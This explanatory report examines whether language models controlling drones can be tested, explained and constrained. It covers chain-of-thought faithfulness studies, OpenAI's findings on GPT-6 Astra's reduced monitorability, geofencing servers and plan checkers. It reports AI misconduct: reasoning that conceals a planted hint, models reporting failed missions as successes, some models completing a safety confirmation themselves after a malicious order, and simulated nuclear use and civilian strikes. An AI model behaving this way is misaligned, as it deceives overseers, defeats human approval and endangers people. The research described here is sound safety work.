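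A model that answers consistently is not necessarily restrained. Gemini was the most consistent model in Jensen's escalation scenarios, and it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers. DeepSeek, the least consistent, recommended far more nuclear threats, and 78% of its nuclear answers were to prompts that it answered with a non-nuclear option in another run. A buyer who looked only at agreement between runs would prefer Gemini without learning how often it chose nuclear weapons.

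People can also predict a model's tendencies without being able to predict each decision. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports that four models started wars at very different rates. Adding rival powers made war more common for all four, by 5 to 30 percentage points. Letting the players communicate reduced war for three, and the fourth had no wars even without communication. A planner could use these patterns to decide when a model needs closer supervision, but they wouldn't be a sufficient basis for approving a particular strike.

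Repeatability lets engineers reproduce a fault and confirm that they have fixed it. But it also means that eight identical drones given the same bad phrase and the same data would all make the same mistake, and that asking again would produce the same answer.

If a model's answers to the same order vary, software can ask it several times and treat disagreement as a warning. This catches occasional errors but not errors the model makes most of the time. If the model misreads a particular order 10% of the time, the majority of three independent answers will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. If it misreads the order 80% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 90% of the time, and the agreement will make the error look more trustworthy.

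### How many orders testers would need

United States policy requires realistic testing of weapons but doesn't specify how many trials are enough. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of misreading any one order, and that its mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one misreading in *n* orders is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10% for 100 orders, 63% for 1,000 and over 99% for 5,000. A unit that gives its drones 200 orders a day reaches 1,000 in five days, so the model will probably misread at least one order in its first week.

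Testers face the reverse problem, because they don't know the true rate and have to infer it from trials. If the rate were 0.1%, the chance of *n* trials without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.1%, testers need a clean run so long that a model with that rate would manage it at most 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

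So they need about 3,000 orders with no misreadings. (The same method gives the roughly 300 clean missions needed to support a limit of 1%.) If one misreading occurs, they need about 4,700 orders in total to support the same claim, provided they planned for that possibility in advance.

The test can also fail models that meet the standard. A model that misreads one order in 2,000, half the error rate the standard allows, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 orders without a mistake. A model that misreads one in 10,000 has a 74% chance. To be fairly sure of passing, a developer needs a model much better than the standard requires.

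Running three thousand trials is practical in simulation, and demanding but conceivable for spoken orders with no flying. It would be a very large programme for complete missions with real drones. The bigger problem is that the calculations rely on assumptions that tend not to hold in military use.

Repeated runs of the same order are not independent. If a model is fully deterministic, running one order 3,000 times provides a single trial. For a model that varies, statisticians use a rough correction:

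effective trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of runs per order, and *r* measures how alike the runs of one order are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 300 orders run ten times each and *r* at 0.5, the 3,000 trials give about as much information as 545 independent trials. If there were no failures, the results would support an upper limit of about 0.55% on the failure rate, more than five times the limit if all 3,000 trials were independent. Jensen and colleagues avoided this error by treating the scenario, not the individual answer, as their unit of analysis.

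Mistakes within one mission can also cluster. In Drinkall's results, Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90 civilian strikes per simulation. Each simulation involved up to 252 choices, with six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns. If the strikes had been independent, about 59% of the simulations would have contained at least one. Only a sixth did, and those averaged more than five strikes each. One possible reason is that an early strike led the other countries to retaliate.

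Changed conditions are a more ordinary problem. Say that a model misreads 0.1% of clear orders, which is what the testers used, but 2% of orders sent over a noisy radio. If one order in ten arrives over a noisy radio in the field, the overall rate is:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%

The chance of at least one misreading in 1,000 orders then rises from 63% to about 95%, although the model has not changed. New maps, unfamiliar accents and a different mix of missions can raise the misreading rate, and so can a model update.

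Random testing estimates how often a model fails on inputs like those in the test, so the estimate no longer applies when an enemy chooses the inputs. If one input in a million made a model leave its search area, three thousand random trials would have only a 0.3% chance of including it. An enemy with a copy of the model, perhaps from a captured drone or because the developer published the weights, could search for that input for months and then present it on every flight. If the model is deterministic and the enemy can reproduce the input exactly, the model will fail every time.

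Testers can hire people to attack the model before an enemy does, and should fix the flaws those people find. But a month without a successful attack can't give testers a 95% confidence limit on the failure rate, because the result depends on the attackers' skill as well as on the model.

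## Whether explanations help operators and match what the model did

Testing can show how often a model misreads orders, but not whether the plan on an officer's screen is one of the bad ones. An explanation is supposed to help the officer judge that. It should lead people to better decisions, and it should be faithful, meaning that it matches what caused the model's output. An explanation can have one of these qualities without the other. A printout of the model's billions of multiplications would be faithful but useless, and a false reason might lead an officer to the right decision by luck.

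### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA planned a programme on explanation in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues write in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* that its goal was to help end users understand, trust and manage AI systems. Gunning and Aha write more carefully, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, of systems that users can "appropriately" trust. The qualifier matters because more trust helps an operator only if the trusted outputs are right.

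In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, David Gunning (2016) divided the work into models that are easier to explain, interfaces that present the explanations, and the psychology of what makes an explanation work. According to AFCEA, a defence electronics association, the XAI programme was intended to support analysts and to record what autonomous uncrewed systems did.

In an update with the same title, Gunning (2017) wrote that a user should be able to find out why the system did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds and fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. Only the "why" questions clearly concern a single decision. Good test results could answer most of the others.

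In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood (2024) credits DARPA with much of the field's growing visibility. But DARPA's explainable AI programme ended before language models came into wide use, and researchers are still testing its central hope that explanations improve people's decisions.

### Twenty drone alerts and three groups

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, August 2026) reports one such test, involving software that monitors a drone's network traffic and movements for signs of a cyberattack. The researchers divided 57 people equally among three conditions. Everyone audited the same 20 alerts, judging whether the software's verdict was right and what had caused each alert.

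One group saw only the verdict. Another had a dashboard showing which measurements had most influenced the verdict, how each one generally affected the chance of an attack, and what change would have reversed the verdict. This group could also change the measurements and see the result. The third group questioned a chat assistant built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama language model. The assistant ran the same analyses and described the results in prose, so the dashboard and chat groups had much the same evidence in different forms.

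The researchers chose alerts so that the software was right on 14 and wrong on six. They also made its stated confidence a poor guide to whether it was right. Participants gave one judgement before using their interface and another afterwards.

| Average result | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched to the software's verdict when it was right and they had been wrong | 35% | 50% | 48% |
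| Kept their own judgement when it was right and the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final decisions that were correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation raised accuracy. However, someone who accepted all 20 verdicts without checking them would have been right on 14, or 70%. The chat group barely beat that score, and the dashboard group beat it by less than one alert.

If participants could only accept or reject each verdict, the group without explanations would have accepted about 10.6 of the 14 correct verdicts and 4.2 of the six wrong ones, based on the averages. The dashboard group would have accepted 13 and 4.2, and the chat group 13 and 4.8. On these figures, the explanations improved results by leading people to accept more correct verdicts, but did not help them reject wrong ones. The sharp fall in the third row of the table covers only the wrong verdicts that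 a participant had initially judged correctly.

People rated the chat's explanations slightly higher than the dashboard's for usefulness and related qualities (4.10 against 3.90), and trusted the chat and the dashboard almost equally (4.23 and 4.20). Nguyen and colleagues suspect that fluent prose made the software's advice easier to accept and its uncertainty easier to miss, which is plausible but unproven. They found statistical differences among the three groups but did not test the dashboard against the chat directly. A rough calculation from the spread of scores suggests that chance could easily explain the gap in accuracy between those two, and might explain the gap in the third row.

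The participants had experience with AI, but not necessarily with drones, and they were reviewing past incidents. An operator would have less time to check anything during a flight. The researchers suggest making people check the software's claim against a chart before they confirm a response, at least when the software's confidence is low. Because this would deliberately slow people down, it is more suitable for audits than for strikes.

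### Planting a hint in the question

The explanations in that experiment came from calculations on a small classifier. The researchers could check them by replacing the measurements that supposedly mattered most and seeing whether the verdict became less likely. A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, is harder to check and isn't guaranteed to match what determined the answer.

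So researchers plant a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say B. Then they ask again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, although C is wrong. If the model now picks C, they look for the professor in its reasoning. The score is:

faithfulness rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers that changed to match the hint

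Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so an officer shouldn't assume that a detailed explanation is faithful. When reinforcement learning made models exploit the hints more often, they still mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

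These figures cover only answers that a planted hint had changed, so they don't mean that three-quarters of Claude's reasoning was false. They also don't directly measure its reasoning on ordinary questions.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and hints based on Anthropic's six types. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of these cases. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest rate at 39.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale the highest at 89.9%. The rate had little relation to model size, although the two smallest models of known size, which might fit on a drone, scored 57% and 61%.

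DeepSeek-R1 appeared in both studies and scored 74.8% in the second, almost double its earlier result. Young gives three likely reasons: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and he counted a broader range of statements as acknowledgement. The last reason is a serious problem for anyone who wants to put a faithfulness score in a contract, because the score depends on how it is measured. Young scored the same answers in two ways, once with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and once with keyword rules backed by a panel of three other models. For the professor hint, the judge rated 53.9% of answers faithful, while the keyword method rated 97.3% faithful. The keyword rules counted any mention of the professor, whereas the judge assessed whether the reasoning depended on the professor. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models by one method and first by the other.

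The kind of hint mattered too. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. They also acknowledged the professor hint less often than average. The hints they acknowledged least often resemble ordinary material in a headquarters. A planning model may receive a colonel's opinion or last week's flight plan along with an order, and either could change the route without appearing in the stated reasons.

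Software often shows operators only the final answer, which may leave out what influenced it. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, one of OpenAI's models with public weights, the figures were 93% and zero. Young thinks the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A more ordinary explanation is that he asked them to select one option, and a short answer has little room to explain how it was reached. In either case, an investigator would learn much more from the reasoning than from the answer, so a unit that saves only the answers discards the better evidence.

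### Whether the hint test is fair

The test can be too harsh. Young asked each question only once without a hint, and models sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason. If an answer changed to C by chance, reasoning that left out the professor would be accurate, but the test would mark it as unfaithful.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. If the hint is a professor's opinion that the answer is C, a model might examine C more closely, find a real argument for it and report that argument. The reasoning would then describe most of what happened but omit the hint that started it. *Thought Branches* (2025) lists several ways a hint could work, such as pushing the model into a bad argument or adding a slight bias at every step that builds up unnoticed. Researchers can distinguish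 these by restarting the model from different points in its reasoning and recording how the final answers change.

When an explanation of a drone's decision omits what first led the model to it, the omitted information may matter most. Suppose an old report leads a planning model to prefer the eastern route to a bridge, and the model then explains its choice with three true sentences about wind and terrain. An officer who knew about the report could check whether it was still valid, but one who read only the explanation would have no reason to look for it.

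### GPT-6 Astra's shorter reasoning

Reasoning that is only partly faithful can still reveal a lot about what a model did. OpenAI measures this as "monitorability", or how well a monitor can work out what a model did from its reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also passed Andon Labs' drone benchmark that month, so the decrease affects a model that people might want to use with drones.

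OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model read Astra's reasoning, its actions, or both, and answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had changed its answer. Monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions, which is a good argument for keeping the reasoning available. But Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's, mostly because it was shorter and more often empty or nearly empty.

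When OpenAI compared long reasoning passages of equal length, much of the gap closed, but it remained in two tests, including one on health questions that contained a patient's own opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Yet Astra's final answers on those questions cited the opinion more often than Sol's did. An investigator would therefore want both the reasoning and the answer, since either may include something missing from the other.

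OpenAI also says its own tests show that Astra is more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions. That is reassuring about the model's behavior but doesn't help anyone who has to account for one of its decisions. Astra can also do more without writing down its reasoning. When it does, there is no written reasoning to explain the decision or to mislead anyone about it.

Later models may put even less of their reasoning into text. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) covers Astra's use of "looped Transformers", a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly before producing each word. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the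 company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

### What a model's internals can tell an operator

If the text is unreliable, researchers in a field called interpretability can try to read the numbers inside the model. One of their main tools is the probe, a small program that learns to predict something from a model's internal state. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland, 2026) reviews probes that predict whether a statement is true, whether the model is about to make something up, and whether it will refuse a request. Other probes can identify the final answer well before the model writes it.

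An operator could use such a probe as a warning light. It might come on when the model's internal state resembled earlier cases in which the model had invented a coordinate, and the operator would then check the map. The warning wouldn't include a reason, and the probe's developers would have to measure its false alarms and misses on real flight plans, as with any other recogniser.

Finding out why a model chose something is much harder. Many methods explain how a model produced one token, but a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers, each drawn at random from the likely options. Levy and colleagues tested two simple signals, how strongly the final answer drew on each part of the prompt and how much probability the model gave that answer. They compared these signals with how the model behaved when they changed the prompt or ran it again. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking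 and 0 is no better than guessing, the signals scored between 0.02 and 0.21.

Pictures that highlight the parts of an image that a model used are easier to read, but they can mislead. Wood retells an example in which software marked the parts of a dog's photograph that supported the label "Siberian husky", and then the parts that supported "transverse flute". The two pictures were almost the same. A drone operator who saw a vehicle's outline highlighted might take it as proof that the vehicle was a military truck, although the picture for "farm lorry" could look identical.

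Probes also require access to the model's internals. An army that holds a model's weights can build its own probes, but if the supplier keeps the weights private, only the supplier can. OpenAI, for one, is still investigating alternatives that include monitoring Astra's internal activity, and it isn't sure they will keep it confident that it can detect misbehaviour as models improve.

### Wood's case against a general requirement

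Wood argues that explainability matters less in military AI than official bodies suppose. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI to explain. An anti-radiation missile, for example, homes in on signals from radar stations and jammers. Soldiers need to know when it works and when it doesn't, and training can teach them that without explaining why. Many other weapons have software simple enough to explain easily. Some opaque software is used in situations where targeting mistakes are unlikely, such as dogfights between jets.

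That leaves opaque systems in riskier jobs, where Wood asks who would read the explanation. If a drone operates without supervision, nobody reads one during the mission. An explanation written in advance would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light the drone might meet, so it would be either too long to use or incomplete. If someone is supervising, a short explanation may omit the factor that is about to cause a mistake, and a full one may take longer to read than the fighting allows.

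He also worries that commanders may assume anyone trained on one explainable system can operate another, and that officials may treat explainability as a "check box" that makes a weapon fit to deploy.

Wood would rather have "handlers" who train with a system and know its habits, as a soldier knows a combat dog. Nobody can look inside a dog's mind, but its handler can usually tell when it is about to misbehave, and can tell better than an animal psychologist who knows more theory about dogs. Wood says he can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, and doubts that a written guide would let a stranger do the same.

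Wood's example of failure is Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook for a fighter and shot down, killing 290 people. He attributes this to bad teamwork between people and machines, including too much confidence in the ship's combat system, a problem that more explainable software would not have fixed.

He isn't against explanations. He thinks engineers who design systems or find faults in them should have as many as possible.

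### Investigators and other replies

*Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a need that Wood's categories don't quite cover. If a soldier uses an AI-enabled weapon and the result breaks the laws of war, a tribunal should be able to re-create what happened from audit trails and other documents. An engineer can retrain a model to remove a fault without settling who was to blame, but the tribunal has to decide whether the handler sent the drone into conditions he knew were bad, the developer concealed a known fault, or an enemy fed the drone false data. A handler's feel for the machine won't answer that question, especially as Wood concedes that people can't fully put such knowledge into words.

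This reply is persuasive, but it supports records more than explanations, since an audit trail doesn't require the model to give reasons.

*A Path Towards Legal Autonomy* (2024) argues that accountability for weapon systems requires that people can explain decisions and trace them back to their logic and data. That is too strong, because courts already hold commanders responsible for the acts of soldiers whose thoughts nobody can trace. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) recommends a more workable standard, that the law for now expect about as much explanation from AI systems as from people. A court asks a soldier why he fired and checks his answer against the other evidence, and it could treat a model's stated reasons similarly. But a soldier remembers the event, while a language model questioned a month later can only write a new account from whatever records it receives. The reasoning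 saved at the time is better evidence than that account, even with the faithfulness rates that Anthropic and Young found.

The comparison with dogs also has weaknesses. A handler gets to know a dog over years, but a software update can change a drone's behavior overnight. One person may also have to command eight drones, which leaves little attention for each one. Drones are easier to learn in one respect, because copies of the same model share the same tendencies. Experience with a drone that has exploded on its target therefore still helps with the next one.

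Explanations also seem to be of some use to decision-makers. In the alert experiment, accuracy rose from 62% to 74% with a dashboard, though Wood could answer that people auditing past alerts are closer to his fault-finders than to soldiers in combat. The Vincennes example is also less one-sided than it looks, because Wood's own source blames a poor interface as well as overconfidence. Better interfaces were one of the three parts of DARPA's programme.

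Wood argues convincingly that an operator with seconds to decide will usually gain more from training and firm limits than from a paragraph of explanation. His argument doesn't justify buying a system whose decisions nobody can reconstruct afterwards, and he doesn't claim it does.

### Forecasting the behaviour instead

If an explanation is meant to let people anticipate what a system will do, it may be simpler to train a person or another model to anticipate it. Levy and colleagues took the second approach. They ran a small reasoning model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, ten times on each question to measure how often it repeated an answer. Then they deleted one part of the question at a time and ran each shortened version ten times to measure how much the answer depended on that part. For each of these two measurements, they trained a separate copy of the model to predict the result from a single run.

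Forecasting the effect of deletions would be useful for the order to photograph the bridge and keep away from the village. A forecaster would estimate from the plan already on the screen whether the village had affected the route, so the officer wouldn't have to resubmit the order without mentioning the village.

The researchers compared their forecasters with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same reasoning as ordinary text. For another small model, Qwen3.5-2B, the forecaster scored 0.74 on the same scale when predicting repeatability, against 0.22 for GPT-5.4 and 0.27 for Claude. On deletions it scored 0.65, against 0.42 and 0.52. It needed less than one ten-thousandth of the computing power that the researchers estimated for the larger models. The written reasoning evidently contains patterns that a capable reader misses when treating it as prose, and an officer would probably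 miss them too.

Forecasters can fail on unfamiliar material. When one trained on factual claims and mathematical problems was first tested on logic puzzles, its score for predicting repeatability was 0.005, no better than guessing. Further training on the puzzles raised it to 0.44. If a unit switched from survey flights to flood rescue, its forecaster might fail in the same way just when the unit needed a warning. The forecaster would probably also need retraining whenever the model changed. For the models in the study, training took under 24 hours on four data-centre processors, which is practical on a base but not on the front line. Because each forecaster is about as large as the model it predicts, running even one on board would roughly double the memory a drone needs.

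A model can also score high on repeatability and still fail, for example by sending the drone over the village every time. Forecasters for military use would have to learn from outcomes, such as whether the route stayed inside its limits, and someone would have to label thousands of simulated flights to train them.

People can learn in much the same way. An instructor could show a trainee an order and a map, ask what the drone will do, and then run the simulation to reveal the answer.

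Instructors should count the failures trainees catch separately from their false alarms, because overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose a drone carries out 980 of 1,000 orders correctly. A trainee who always predicts success is right 98% of the time but catches none of the 20 failures. One who flags 40 orders, including 15 of the failures, is right only 97% of the time but is far more useful. Practice sets should also include many more failures than handlers would see in a normal week. After a model update, handlers would need to qualify again on orders they hadn't seen before.

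## Research drones that check a language model's plan before flight

Engineers can put ordinary software between a language model and a drone, in addition to using trained handlers and forecasting models to anticipate what the language model will do. The language model proposes a plan or command, and a program with fixed rules accepts, corrects or rejects it. Civilian researchers have built several systems of this kind and published far more about their tests than anyone has about Fury. Few such systems are in everyday use. In the developer survey by Chen and colleagues, only about 19% of teams had deployed a project that combined drones and language models, apparently four of the 21 that had tried.

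*PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) describes a simple system built at the University of Bern. A language model reads the order once and writes the whole mission as a list of standard actions, such as taking off or flying to a point. Separate software carries out the list and calls the model again only if an action fails. Before each movement, the software checks the planned height and position. If the height is out of range, it substitutes the nearest permitted one. If the destination is outside a boundary around the take-off point, it blocks the movement and sends the model the reason, so the model can try another plan.

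These checks involve only geometry, so testers can verify them without understanding the language model, and replacing the model doesn't weaken them. The Bern team tried 108 orders in simulation but published no success rates.

### A drone server that distrusts the model

Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), of the University of California, Irvine, published much more thorough tests in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*. They connected language models to drones through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A server that uses the protocol publishes a list of its functions, and any compatible application can offer them to whichever model it runs. The Irvine server has 98 drone functions. When the model calls one, the server either passes the command to the autopilot or blocks it.

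Every request goes through the same sequence of checks. The server identifies the user and looks up the drone's state. It then works out how dangerous the request is, whether this user may make it, and whether requests are arriving too fast. The most dangerous requests, such as cutting the motors, also need a confirmation code. Next, the server checks the request against limits on height, speed and position, then against the geofence, and then against conditions such as whether the drone is already in the air. The server logs both approvals and refusals, and it blocks the command if the checking software fails.

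The server's geofence is separate from the autopilot's own, which someone may have switched off. If the server loses track of the drone's state, it still allows the drone to land or return but blocks take-offs and new movements. Leaving out the checks would save little time, because they add a median of 0.12 milliseconds to each command, while the models typically took 0.6 to 3 seconds to make each decision.

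### What the fence stopped and what it didn't

Ramos Silva and Burke ran eleven model configurations on simulated drones with two open-source autopilots, PX4 and ArduPilot. In one task, the model was ordered to fly 50 kilometres north, far beyond the geofence. It declined in 48 of the 110 trials. In the other 62 it sent the command, and the server blocked it every time. The order was the same in every trial, so the 62 blocked attempts are closer to one test than to 62 separate ones, but they show that the geofence worked whichever model sent the command.

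The models did less well on six ordinary tasks, such as flying a square or changing a setting and restoring it. Success rates ranged from 76% to 100% on ArduPilot and from 60% to 100% on PX4. A geofence can keep a drone safe but may not help it complete such tasks.

Across the study, 123 of 1,037 scored trials failed. In the largest group of failures, which had 20 trials, the model sent its next command before the drone had arrived. It treated the reply "success" as confirmation of arrival, but the reply meant only that the drone had accepted the command. Models reported 62 of the 123 failures as successes, in 30 cases by repeating a false message generated by the server. One model reported that its mission was complete while giving a position 1,209 metres from the launch point. Ramos Silva and Burke caught these errors because they judged every trial from flight data instead of the model's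 report.

The models were also poor at keeping time. When the researchers asked for a hover of about ten seconds, the drones hovered for between 1.1 and 26.7 seconds, and only 26 of 110 hovers came within two seconds of the requested time. A language model has no clock, so it can only let time pass by making more requests. A related weakness affected long flights, and models supervising a survey with sixteen waypoints succeeded in only three of nine trials. In a longer survey, where the server kept track of the survey and a script gave the commands, the drone flew for 37.8 minutes and continued through a four-minute disconnection.

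The team also flew three small quadcopters in netted cages, with a safety pilot ready to take over. Of 27 scored trials, 25 succeeded, and the server refused a mid-flight command that would have sent one drone 30 metres beyond its fence. The trials show that the arrangement works on real aircraft, but not how well it works over distance or in bad weather. Ramos Silva and Burke point out that they wrote the safety tests themselves and that no outside team has attacked the system.

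### SwarmGPT's corrected flight paths

Refusing individual commands is less useful in a swarm, because two paths that are each acceptable can still cross. SwarmGPT, which designs drone displays to music, adjusts the paths instead. Jiao, Patel and colleagues (2023) described an early version in *Swarm-GPT* that let users preview a display in simulation and change it by typing a new request. The team had already used it at three live events.

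*SwarmGPT* (Schuck, Dahanaggamaarachchi and colleagues, 2024) describes the version developed at the Technical University of Munich. GPT-4 receives the timing and loudness of the beats and plans the drones' movements between them. A safety filter then searches for a smooth path for each drone that stays close to this plan. The path must keep the drone inside the arena, within its speed and thrust limits, and clear of its neighbours' predicted positions. The filter recalculates eight times a second.

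The researchers compared two ways for the model to express a design. It could write coordinates for every drone, or choose from 12 ready-made movements, such as a spiral or a wave, and set details such as speed. They tried 15 performances at each swarm size.

| Method | 10 drones | 50 drones | 200 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates for every drone | about 50% usable | under 20% | 0% |
| Ready-made movements | about 85% | lower than with 10 | about 65% |

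When the software reported an error in a ready-made design and let the model retry up to twice, the success rate rose to between 85% and 100%. A design failed if it was badly formatted or put two drones in the same place, so these figures measure how often the filter received a usable design, not how often drones crashed.

With 20 drones, the filter moved the ready-made designs by an average of 8.5 centimetres and the coordinate designs by 23 centimetres. It took 2.9 milliseconds per drone to run in a swarm of 10 and 23.1 milliseconds in a swarm of 200. The team flew up to 20 real drones, using paths computed in advance and an indoor tracking system. In simulation, the filter prevented collisions that the unfiltered designs would have caused. Schuck and colleagues warn, however, that it may find no solution if a design is too far from anything the drones can fly.

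### A survey of the north field

An audience won't notice if a drone is 23 centimetres out of place, but in other uses, a correction that makes a flight safe can prevent it from achieving its purpose.

Suppose a farmer types, "Survey the north field, stay below 60 metres, keep off the road." The model turns this into a short form listing the area, the flying height, the distance between parallel passes, and the width of the strip to avoid on each side of the road. It picks the field labelled "North" on the farm's map as the area and sets the strip at 20 metres, a figure the farmer never gave. Restricting the model to a form like this can also save time. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes TypeFly, a drone system whose small command language cut the time to write a plan to under half a second, about a tenth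 of what free-form code takes.

The model proposes flying at 80 metres with passes 70 metres apart. If the camera photographs a strip as wide as the drone is high, neighbouring strips overlap by 10 metres. But the checking software has a ceiling of 55 metres, which leaves a margin below the farmer's limit. (The farmer should enter that limit separately. If the model fills it in, the model can get the rule wrong as well as the plan.)

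If the software lowers the drone to 55 metres, as the Bern system would, the passes stay 70 metres apart and leave unphotographed gaps of 15 metres. On a field 300 metres wide, the flight would stay within the height limit but miss about a fifth of the crop. Rejecting the plan works better here, because the model then makes a new plan at 55 metres with passes 45 metres apart, which takes seven passes instead of five. The software rejects this plan too, because the drone would turn over the road, and the model moves the turn inside the field.

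The height check also needs a reference point, because heights above sea level and heights above the launch point are easy to confuse. Ramos Silva and Burke report that this kind of mix-up turned "20 m above home" into a command to fly underground five times during their own programming. Suppose the farm drone's software measures height from the take-off point, and the land drops by ten metres at the far end of the field. The drone will be 65 metres above the ground there, but the check will still pass.

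The farmer now sees a map with the chosen field shaded, the flight path, the height and its reference point, and the 20-metre strip marked as the model's own choice. He presses "approve", but as with plan approval in Fury, he has approved only what the screen showed him. His approval has to go directly to the checking software. On the Irvine server, the confirmation code came back through the same conversation the model was using, and some models that had received a malicious order completed the confirmation themselves. Ramos Silva and Burke recommend a second step on a channel the model can't write to, but they haven't built this step yet.

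### What the log can explain

Suppose the farm recently rented another field farther north, and everyone there now calls that one "the north field". The farmer glances at a green rectangle, approves it, and gets photographs of the wrong crop. The log might contain the following.

| Question | Log entry | Does it answer the question? |
|---|---|---|
| What did the farmer order? | His exact words and the time | Yes |
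| What did the model propose? | All three plans, with the values it supplied | Yes |
| What did the software check? | Each rule, its limit and the result | Yes |
| Who approved the flight? | The farmer's name, the time and the map he saw | Yes, though not how carefully he looked |
| Where did the drone go? | Its recorded positions and heights | Yes, within the accuracy of its instruments |
| Why did the model choose this field? | At most, a reason the model wrote | No |

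The model may have matched the farmer's words to the label, or it may have chosen the first field on a list. The log alone doesn't show which happened. As with the village in the bridge order, engineers could test this by removing the label and resending the order.

The log is still enough to fix the problem. It shows that the map was out of date, that the screen displayed the wrong field and that the farmer approved it. He can relabel the map without knowing anything about the model's calculations.

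Flight records can also be wrong. The barometer on one Irvine drone warmed up beside other electronics, then cooled at take-off in the air from the propellers. The autopilot registered the change as a climb and lowered the drone, while every height display stayed steady. A log built from those readings would have shown level flight. The Irvine log also has no digital signature to help an investigator detect later changes.

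### Using models to check the meaning

Some researchers have added checks on whether a plan does what the user asked. *AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) tests a mission program in stages. It first looks for programming errors, then asks a language model whether the program covers everything in the order. Finally, it flies the mission in a simulator and examines the path. A program that passes the error check can still survey a field in the wrong direction or leave part of it out.

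In 50 runs covering five types of mission, success rose from 34% to 88% when the system could send a program back for rewriting up to three times. Success was 44% when the system checked only the program and 56% when it checked only the simulated flight, so the two checks evidently catch different mistakes. But when a mission has no single correct path, a language model makes the final assessment from a list of positions and a written description of the surroundings. Astu and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee. If the simulator used an old map of the farm, the simulated survey would look correct even though it covered the wrong field.

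*As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) tests a more mathematical approach on a ground-based farm robot. One language model writes a plan from a mission order. A second model separately turns the same order into a logical formula that specifies which actions must happen and in what sequence. A third model, from a different company, checks whether sample missions that fit the formula also match the order. Conventional software then searches every possible run of the plan for one that breaks the formula.

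The method caught some misunderstandings. "Take 2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other" could mean, among other things, two readings at each tree or one at each. The third model rejected the first interpretation, and the second model corrected its formula. Overall, 63 of 70 attempts at 14 missions succeeded, but a vaguely worded request for samples from the north, centre and east of an orchard succeeded in only two of five attempts.

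One farmer asked for a 300-foot row of seeds in a field measuring about 285 by 275 feet. The models had the field's dimensions, but the plan would still have taken the robot out of the field. What appears to be the same mission scored five successes out of five. The formula covered the order of the actions but not the length of the field. A simple boundary check like the one in the Bern system would have caught the mistake, so checks on meaning are a poor substitute for fixed limits.

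### Where fixed rules run out

Software can check a rule only if it can measure what the rule limits. A drone can estimate its height and position fairly well. To apply a rule such as "Stay 30 metres from people", however, the software must first find the people, usually with an image recogniser. If the recogniser misses someone sitting under a tree, the software has no distance to check for that person.

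"Do not harm civilians" is much harder to turn into a rule. Whether a person is a civilian depends on their role and what they are doing, which a camera may not show. No height, map coordinate or item of clothing is enough to establish it. Software can use a map to enforce a ban on flying near a hospital, but the map doesn't show who is standing in the road outside. Ramos Silva and Burke accept a similar limit for their own server, which can refuse an unsafe command that it can characterise but "cannot guarantee the commander's intent".

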